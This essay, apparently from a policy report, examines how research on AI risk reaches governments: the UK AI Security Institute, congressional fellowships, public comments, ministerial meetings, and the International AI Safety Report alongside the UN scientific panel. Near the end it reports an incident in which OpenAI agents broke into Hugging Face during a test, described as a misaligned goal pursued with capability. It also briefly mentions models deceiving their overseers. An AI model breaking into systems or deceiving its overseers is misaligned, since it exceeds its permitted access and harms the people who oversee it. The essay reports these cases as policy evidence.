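In November, AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, was a lot closer because AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that they also warned there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

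Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, including that they "remain highly uncertain" about it. He also asked AISI to publish the letter, as 10 Downing Street reported. The uncertainty came through much more clearly than the caveats had in April, probably because he quoted the researchers directly instead of having officials summarise them. Publication let others compare his account with the letter, which is rarely possible with advice from inside government.

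The letter arrived at a good moment. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to a *Financial Times* assessment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The article also quotes a commentator who thought it had taken both the letter and November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to make him take AI seriously. An AISI director can send a letter in the week when a prime minister is most likely to read it, but this one might have had little effect in July, however good their relationship.

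### Depending on developers' goodwill

AISI can test unreleased models only because developers let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US officials had reviewed them. Politico broke the story, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI hadn't received Mythos 5.1, a newer version of the model it had tested in April. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which de Zoete attributed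 to AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Those relationships are valuable, but a friendly company can't do much if its own government objects. British ministers then spent weeks in talks with US officials and the companies, partly at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that anyone who relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

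Because developers grant access voluntarily, a government that depends on it may hesitate to regulate them. When the government announced AISI's new name in 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, so it was courting a company that its own institute tests. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some analysts thought closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. It is some reassurance that AISI has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has softened or withheld other findings.

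Voluntary testing has advantages too, since developers may be more open with a tester that can't fine them, and AISI could start work without waiting for a law. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to keep some of these advantages by leaving AISI as it is and creating a separate regulator with the power to demand independent checks and stop dangerous releases. Under its plan, described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept and AISI would supply the evidence, a role close to Pielke's science arbiter. A British law could force a reluctant company to choose between allowing tests and losing British customers, but it might not help if the US government forbade the company to share its model.

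### Why evaluations suit officials

Few research fields have acquired their own government institute as quickly as AI safety, and the kind of work its researchers offer may be part of the reason. An evaluation gives officials a number they can compare with last year's. It can also come with practical advice, such as applying security updates. The ministers' letter used both the numbers and the advice from the Mythos evaluation.

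Evaluations have also helped the idea spread. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall said the Mythos test had made many countries interested in learning from AISI. She was promoting her own department's work, but a test method is fairly easy to share with another government.

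Officials risk paying most attention to whatever researchers can measure. Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that the early institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect concerns such as fairness and bias. The same problem arises within safety research, where a model's success rate on hacking tasks is much easier to report than the chance that people will lose control of AI. Officials can also recommend an existing certificate to address hacking, but they have nothing comparable for loss of control. Burnham's cabinet committee and G20 plans are reasonable first steps on loss of control, but they leave most decisions for later.

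### Fellows in congressional offices

The US testing body is part of the executive branch, while members of Congress have to write laws themselves, with less help from civil servants than legislators get in a parliamentary system. Transformer quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as saying that the staff who come to him for help typically have a boss who wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. One draft framework for regulating the most advanced models, published in June 2026, is nearly 270 pages long, and somebody in each office has to work out what it would do.

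Companies readily explain AI to policymakers, and their lobbying budgets pay for many briefings. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined, though not all of this money went on AI.

Fellowships are meant to give government offices someone who knows what to ask a company and when to distrust its answers. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in both Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration.

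A fellow doesn't have AISI's laboratory or its access to unreleased models, so she mostly works with other people's findings. But she may be closer to the decision. She can learn which vote is coming and what her member is afraid of, which would take an outside researcher several meetings. She also works for one politician, so other offices have less reason to treat her as neutral. When her placement ends, the office loses her knowledge and contacts unless it hires her.

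### The dispute over who pays

The main objection to these fellowships is about who funds them. Critics say the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, which has a large stake in the rules that fellows help to write. The same worry applies to a philanthropist who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and pays for staff in the offices that will decide how strictly to regulate it. Either funder could influence policy without telling fellows what to say, simply by choosing people who already share its views.

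One defence of the fellowships is that members of Congress decide what to do with a fellow's advice. Another is that an office without technical staff may depend even more on company briefings. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers both industry-funded and privately funded fellowships broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

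Congressional offices could reduce the problems raised by privately funded fellows by choosing the fellows themselves and publishing who pays them. Disclosure would help other people judge how much weight to give a fellow's advice, but it wouldn't make her independent.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to employ researchers in its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to advise legislators on complex technologies. The heads of congressional committees asked for reports, and a politically balanced board of about a dozen legislators approved them. The OTA produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

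| | AISI | Congressional fellow | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | Ministers and departments | One member's office | Committees of both parties |
| Paid by | Government | Often a company or private funder | Congress |
| Main strength | Tests models before release | Knows the office and its deadlines | Both parties had a say in its work |
| Main weakness | Needs developers' permission | Temporary, with possible conflicts of interest | Lost its funding when political priorities changed |

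The OTA's board made it harder for either party to dismiss a report as the other side's work. This gave the office a kind of trust that a fellow can't easily earn and that didn't depend on any one person. That trust wasn't enough to save the office, though, because an institution that works for legislators needs them to keep wanting its advice.

Congress has since replaced part of the OTA. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. He and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, proposed a new version of the OTA in 2018. Other options include expanding the existing team, paying for more committee staff, or creating a congressional office that specialises in regulation.

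The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, a little more than AISI's annual budget. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. A permanent office can work quickly. Germany kept its version of the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

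Kosar thinks the obstacle is that politicians don't want to ask for the money, since voters often assume Congress already has too many staff. Developers could also refuse to let a new OTA test their unreleased models, as they can with AISI. Unlike AISI, however, it would work for Congress, which could require them by law to allow testing, and most of the companies are American.

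## Written evidence and ministerial meetings: who supplies information on AI

Most people who study AI don't work for a government, so they have to write to it or ask for a meeting. In the United States, anyone can comment in writing when a federal agency proposes a rule or requests information. In Britain, departments publish lists of the outside people and organisations their ministers meet. Both channels leave a public record, so anyone can count who supplies information on AI.

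### Public comments to US agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664, about a fifth. Most of the comments they dropped were under two pages and came from individuals, and they also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns. The results therefore describe organisations and unusually thorough citizens more than the general public.

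Tran and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the sources each comment cited. They then sorted about 26,500 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, mostly with simple rules such as whether a web address ended in .gov. More than half were websites, a category that covers anything from company blog posts to technical reports.

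The comparison held comment length constant. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society organisation cited more than nine. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the companies' figure. An asterisk marks a ratio too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
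|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The figures for government bodies are rough, and their ratio for research articles could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. Trade associations cited no more research than companies did, but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies argue informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

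About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that haven't yet passed peer review, and this share didn't differ significantly between groups. A new finding can therefore reach an agency well before a journal publishes it.

### Information capture

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described what she called information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. An agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. A firm that sends hundreds of pages of technical detail takes up officials' time, and smaller groups lack the resources to check it all.

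Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone allow this in AI policy. But they held length constant, which is an odd way to look for it because volume is half of Wagner's theory. The raw totals are more reassuring. Companies submitted more comments than any other group, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the roughly 3,800 research works that the article breaks down by type of organisation.

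Citations don't measure complexity either. A company can describe tests of its own unreleased model at great length without citing anything, and nobody outside the company can check the description. Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence themselves. This criticism is fair for claims that officials can't verify, but a company may have good evidence that it hasn't published. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with published research, but whether they overwhelm them with their own technical claims is still an open question.

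Tran and colleagues had also expected companies to cite their own work more than other groups did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own material, a share not reliably different from those of the other groups. A group of 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 companies and 9 universities, made 55 percent of the self-citations. Universities' own papers made up 40 percent of the research they cited, compared with 16 percent for companies. This contradicts the article's discussion section, which says that companies refer to their own research most often.

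### Who counts as an honest broker

Tran and colleagues also apply Pielke's roles to the commenters. They class civil society organisations as honest brokers because they treat a wide range of evidence as a sign of keeping options open. They place universities and government bodies, which mostly cite the kind of source they produce themselves, closer to science arbiters, and they class companies and trade associations as issue advocates.

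I don't think the data support these labels. A campaign group can cite studies, laws and news reports that all favour the same ban, so even ControlAI would look like an honest broker on this measure if its comments cited enough kinds of source. A company that set out five policy options without citing any sources would look like an advocate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record which options a comment endorsed or how it used its citations, and they suggest that the roles may belong to individual organisations more than to whole sectors.

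An official who wants the full range of options probably has to read several comments by people who disagree with each other.

### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of the submitted comments changed a rule. Many of the proposals and requests haven't yet led to a regulation.

Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other subjects, which has mixed findings. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often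 cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

That is close to symbolic use, so a researcher whose comment is cited in a final rule shouldn't assume it made a difference. Submitting a comment does let her reach the access stage without any contacts, but it gives her little chance to answer an official's questions or find out which clause is still undecided.

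### Counting ministers' meetings in Britain

A company that submits a written comment with little substance may already have made its case in person. lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with other campaigns, also counted British ministers' meetings on AI from October 2024 to December 2025. Their ties to ControlAI matter here too, because the campaign's record looks more impressive if the industry lobby it faces is powerful.

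By one count, ministers across all departments held at least 530 meetings. The science department, DSIT, held 314 of these, or about five a week, with 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had none. These figures don't quite add up, because 28 non-industry meetings and a ratio of 8.7 to 1 imply about 244 industry meetings, which leaves roughly 40 of the 314 unaccounted for.

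DSIT's own lists support the total of 314 meetings better than they support the ratio. They include around 70 meetings whose stated purpose mentions AI for January to March 2025 (DSIT, 2025), about 35 for July to September (DSIT, 2025) and about 75 for October to December (DSIT, 2026). That is about 180 in three quarters, or 300 in five at the same rate, so 314 is plausible.

However, about 37 of those 180 meetings were with academics, universities, unions, charities and other non-commercial organisations. This is already more than the 28 that lgonza and the co-author give for all five quarters. The remaining meetings outnumber these 37 by about four to one.

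The size of the gap probably depends on how one sorts the entries. Fei-Fei Li, who met ministers several times, is a Stanford professor who also runs an AI company. One entry from July 2025 covers 21 organisations, most of them non-commercial, which discussed public attitudes towards AI, and it could be counted once or 21 times. Universal Music and Sony Music are industry, but they came to talk about AI and copyright, where their interests often conflict with those of AI developers. Ministers clearly met companies much more than anyone else, but a ratio of 8.7 to 1 is too precise.

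Only three of the 180 meeting entries mention AI safety. All three are from the last quarter of 2025, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met the Center for AI Safety, Stanford University and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. DSIT (2025) records a meeting a year earlier between the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the Ada Lovelace Institute on "AI safety and regulation". By contrast, "To discuss the UK's AI ecosystem" appears repeatedly.

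### What the lists leave out

Ministers have less need to meet outside safety researchers if the AI Security Institute briefs them. The institute is part of DSIT, so any such briefings wouldn't appear in a list of outside contacts. A meeting's short description can also leave out that safety was discussed. In September 2025, for example, Narayan met Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce that became the institute, to discuss "UK AI priorities".

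The lists also miss much of the contact with companies. Special advisers, the political appointees who work most closely with ministers, have to declare their meetings with senior media figures (DSIT, 2025), but the same return doesn't cover their meetings with AI companies. Senior officials have a separate list, which shows that the government's chief scientific adviser discussed science funding with DeepMind (DSIT, 2025). The record is weaker for the rest of the civil service. When a peer asked about contact with the AI and creative industries, the minister could give only a "best estimate" of officials' meetings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so ControlAI's briefings of backbenchers wouldn't appear either.

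Even a complete list of meetings wouldn't prove influence, because a meeting can come too late to change anything. The government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for using AI to promote growth, on 13 January 2025. Kyle discussed it with six companies between 6 and 8 January. On 9 and 10 January, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, discussed it with more companies and with groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Trades Union Congress. The six companies met the more senior minister, but none of these meetings is likely to have changed much of the text so close to the launch.

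A minister may also call a meeting to put pressure on a company. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, met Meta about its wearable devices and "the importance of safeguards to online safety".

lgonza and the co-author accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and isn't evidence of undue influence on its own. To show influence, someone would have to know what the company asked for, what the minister intended beforehand and what changed afterwards. The imbalance could still matter through conceptual use. A minister who hears about data centres and investment several times a week, and about loss of control a few times a year, may come to see AI mainly as an economic question without any company having won a particular argument.

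### When officials ask an AI system

Policymakers also get information from AI tools, a newer source that public comments and lists of meetings do not capture. Penta Group, a firm that advises companies on politics, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff between February and April 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common task was background research on policies and issues, at 42 percent.

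"Informs" could mean changing someone's mind or just supplying a few facts for a memo, so the 27 percent doesn't show how influential AI's answers are. The sample also included "key opinion formers", according to Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), and some of them may not hold government posts. Daily AI use was more common among Republicans (69 percent) than Democrats (57 percent), and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a handful of large agencies account for most of the government's AI use.

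An AI summary could help research through the first stages of uptake. An aide with ten minutes and no journal subscription can get the gist of an evaluation and ask the AI basic questions without embarrassment. The understanding stage is riskier, because a summary could easily leave out an important caveat. The British ministers' letter about Mythos Preview did so even though the testers worked for the same government. With an AI summary, the researcher would have no chance to correct the error, because she wouldn't know anyone had read her work.

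Tran and colleagues measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash reads documents of this kind by checking its results against about 100 comments that people had annotated by hand. The model found 90 percent of the sentences that cited a source, but 18 percent of the sentences it returned didn't match the annotations. It is a small model from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But finding citations is simpler than deciding which of a study's limitations matter for a bill.

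An AI system also affects which research an official sees. When a colleague recommends an expert, the official usually knows something about the colleague's views and can allow for them. It's harder to tell why a system used one paper and not another. A law on advanced AI would also regulate the companies that make these systems. Penta's survey didn't test whether their products slant answers about regulation, and an official would find it hard to notice if they did.

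Researchers can reduce these problems by publishing openly and by stating the main limitation in the same sentence as the result, so that people summarizing the work are less likely to leave it out. Before relying on a finding, an office can also e-mail the researcher to check that the summary is right.

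## The International AI Safety Report and the separation of findings from value judgements

A minister who doesn't want to judge between dozens of competing submissions can ask a panel of scientists to summarise the research first. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to do this for advanced AI. It assesses the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. This suits both ministers and scientists, but philosophers of science have doubted since at least the 1950s that anyone can keep value judgements entirely out of such an assessment.

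### How the report is made

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing it until the participating countries find a permanent international host for the report.

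The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedures. Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments that attended the summit each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

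More than 30 people wrote the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so companies could comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

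No government can strike out a sentence it dislikes, which protects the report from political interference. But this also means the report depends heavily on Bengio, who takes sides in public. He signed the extinction statement that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians. In Pielke's terms, he is sometimes an issue advocate and sometimes a science arbiter.

The ban on recommendations helps keep the roles apart. For example, Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) help researchers and organisations with few resources, but that nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. They don't say whether governments should restrict such models. An honest broker would also set out the possible laws.

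### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Newspapers often describe the report as "backed" by about 30 countries, which in practice means that each country nominated someone to the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including Britain, China, India, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed.

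A disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of these governments, so China's nomination doesn't show that Beijing accepts what the report says about loss of control. The United States has no nominee to report the findings back to its government. This may matter more than China's nomination, because most of the leading developers are American. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the report.

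### How governments have used it

Most of the documented uses of the report are closest to symbolic use. The 2026 edition opens with forewords by two ministers, who each connect the report to their own government's existing policy. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, writes that a shared understanding of AI will build trust and "enable adoption". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, links safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. But he also repeats one of the less comfortable findings, that methods for managing the risks are still immature. The British technology secretary quoted the report in a speech, but it is unclear from the speech whether the report had changed his mind.

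There is some evidence of conceptual use at the United Nations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly created to advise governments, cites the report repeatedly and adopts its central idea, the "evidence dilemma". However, Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so the idea passed between closely connected bodies.

The report's clearest effect on another text is on the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The *Consensus* lists research priorities, drawing on the report's first edition and modelling its three-part structure on that edition. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for a Singapore government agency. This comes close to instrumental use, although the *Consensus* is a non-binding research agenda.

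None of these examples shows a government adopting or changing a law because of the report. The panel members may have had less visible effects, since the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page says they will promote the findings in their own countries. Canada's nominee, the government's chief science adviser, is well placed to do that. Ireland's nominee was the deputy head of the national research funder, and he told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he acted as a conduit for the country's AI experts.

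### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone must decide when it is strong enough to accept, and the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

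A minister deciding whether to make developers test their models before release can make the same two errors. Let R be the loss from acting when there is no danger, and L the loss from failing to act when the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)R and doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. She should act when pL is larger than (1 − p)R, that is, when p is larger than R/(R + L).

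Suppose two ministers both accept an estimate that a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real. They agree that a needless law would do 1 unit of harm, but the second minister's figure for the harm of a missed danger is eleven times the first's.

| | R | L | Acts above | Expected cost of acting at 5% | Expected cost of doing nothing at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Do nothing |
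| Second minister | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Act |

Both have reasoned correctly. More research on the danger won't make them agree unless it moves the estimate below 1 percent or above 10 percent.

The formula assumes that acting would prevent the whole loss. If the second minister thinks mandatory testing would prevent only a tenth of it, she should replace 99 with 9.9, which raises her threshold to about 9 percent. She would then decide against the law despite caring just as much about the danger. An apparent clash of values may therefore be a disagreement about whether a policy works, which researchers can study. They have made little progress on this in AI, and the UN panel describes the evidence on how well existing rules and commitments work as thin.

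### Whether scientists can leave the costs to ministers

The usual reply to Rudner comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever makes the decision judge how bad each kind of error would be. This fits democratic government well, since voters can remove a minister who takes too many risks but can't remove a scientist. It is also practical for a report with readers in dozens of countries, because no single threshold for accepting a hypothesis would suit all of them.

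Rudner had anticipated something like this. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent. This objection seems weaker, because the scientist can give a range. A range of 2 to 20 percent would be enough for the second minister to act, and the first minister would see from it that a better estimate is needed.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the argument in 2000, raises the stronger objection that values affect research long before anyone calculates a probability. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides. Counting them as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to miss a real hazard. An AI evaluator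 has a similar problem when a transcript might show a model deceiving its overseers or just getting confused.

Douglas thinks values can help to decide how much evidence to demand but can't take the place of evidence, so scientists aren't entitled to find whatever they want.

The International AI Safety Report involves several such choices, including its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio says the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the UN panel's work. These are sensible reasons, but a minister who reads only this report will read much more about biological weapons than about discrimination.

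Value judgements can also enter through wording. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Someone could reassure ministers by stressing the first half of that sentence or alarm them by stressing the second. The executive summary gives the two ministers no probability to use, so Jeffrey's division of labour doesn't work for the risk on which they disagree most. It was reasonable not to invent a number, but the choice of words has more influence without a reliable estimate beside it.

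The third choice is the baseline. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the report found broad agreement that people should judge open models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. But what already exists changes with every release. Ten successive models could each add little risk, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing each model with its predecessor therefore favours release, even when comparing it with a world that has no such models would favour caution.

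Scientists can't avoid making choices about scope and wording, but they can state them openly. Bengio and colleagues do this for scope in a note listing what they left out. This is harder for wording, because nobody can list every sentence they might have written.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's problem as an evidence dilemma. AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

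R and L are the losses from these two errors. In the dilemma, the minister can also wait and decide later. Suppose another year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. Let q be the chance that, if it is real, the harm arrives before the year is over. The second minister's expected loss is then 0.05 × q × 99, or 4.95q, if she waits and 0.95 if she acts now, so she should wait if q is below about 19 percent. The first minister should prefer waiting to acting whatever q is, since even doing nothing forever has an expected loss of only 0.45.

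Scientists can help estimate p and q, but they have no special authority over R and L. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities that can inform estimates of the first pair. Much of the debate over how much evidence a law needs, which California's legislators have also had, mixes up the two pairs. Someone who says "the evidence isn't strong enough yet" may mean that the danger is improbable, that there is still time to find out, or that regulation would be very expensive.

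Small changes to how people describe the dilemma can also favour one side. Bengio and colleagues name both errors, acting too late and acting too early. In its executive summary, the UN panel says only that it might be too late to act by the time the evidence exists, and leaves out the possibility that an early law does harm. The body of its report is more balanced, but ministers are more likely to read the summary.

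### Four other designs

Governments and scientists have other ways to organise this work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known model, and the UK government says the IPCC's practice helped inspire the AI report's principles. AI already has the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus. Bommasani, also one of the AI report's writers, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, try to form a scientific consensus on questions that matter for policy.

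| Design | Speed | Who settles the wording | Governments' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About one edition a year | The chair | Nominate advisers |
| IPCC | Six assessments in 37 years | Governments and scientists together, for the summary | Edit the summary line by line |
| UN panel | First report four months after first meeting | Its 40 members, by broad consensus | Created the panel and limited its mandate |
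| Singapore Consensus | 2026 edition two months after the conference | A small group of experts, after participants comment | Singapore organises it |
| NeurIPS proposal | Possibly every year | Researchers | None |

The faster designs mostly give governments less control over the wording. They also give governments less reason to feel bound by the result.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, and a scientific bureau chooses the authors from among them. The authors draft a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Bommasani notes that once governments have endorsed the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen its content in climate negotiations.

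Government approval gives the IPCC a big advantage over the International AI Safety Report. A delegation that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to deny it a month later, whereas a government that only nominated an adviser can ignore the whole document. The IPCC also uses standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, which give a minister something closer to the probability she needs.

The process would be far too slow for AI, because a summary that took five years would describe systems that nobody uses any more. The need for agreement may also distort the content. Bommasani cites critics who say that IPCC reports concentrate on expected outcomes, where experts can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. He adds that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus summary is likely to leave out a disputed 3 percent risk, even though that risk could decide the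 matter for a minister whose threshold is 1 percent.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN. An advisory council could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted. This would stop one country from blocking a sentence, but it would also let a large enough majority reword a scientific finding, which the scientists' veto at the IPCC is meant to prevent.

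### The UN panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates according to the United Nations (2026), serve as individuals. They include two Chinese scientists and two Americans, although the US government has no nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel. The General Assembly barred the UN panel from dealing with military AI, a subject on which governments badly need independent advice.

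The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva. On 21 September, it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. The incident had become public only two months earlier. The February edition of the International AI Safety Report used evidence collected before December 2025, so it couldn't have covered the incident.

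*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the press release for the brief, Bengio says that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel separates what happened from what more capable systems might do, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. But the release also calls the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own the "more insidious and grave concern", and "grave" is a judgement about how severe the harm would be.

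The members don't all describe the risks the same way. At an event that day, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio told the same audience that scientists should separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

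The panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses, but its preliminary report doesn't always keep to this. It describes regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists as critical, and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. Both are policy advice, though possibly good advice, from a panel that the UN itself set up.

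The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made the value judgement openly, telling governments "do not wait" at the July launch (UN News, 2026). He also backed the September brief. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief had only just appeared, so it can't have influenced the declaration much, although both may reflect alarm over the same incident.

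The panel's independence is harder to assess than its speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they passed a vague resolution and limited the UN's role to administrative support. This leaves the scientists free to choose their methods, but gives outsiders few rules to hold them to. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel for taking part of its funding from a private fund derived from technology wealth, and calls for each member's interests to be published in detail. The IPCC keeps its members' declarations of interests confidential but has a committee review them. Publication seems more useful for AI, where a member may work for a company whose products the panel assesses.

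### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus avoids much of the conflict over values by limiting itself to what safety researchers should work on next. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the first draft in April 2025. The organisers left out policy research and looked for areas in which competing companies and countries would all gain from sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

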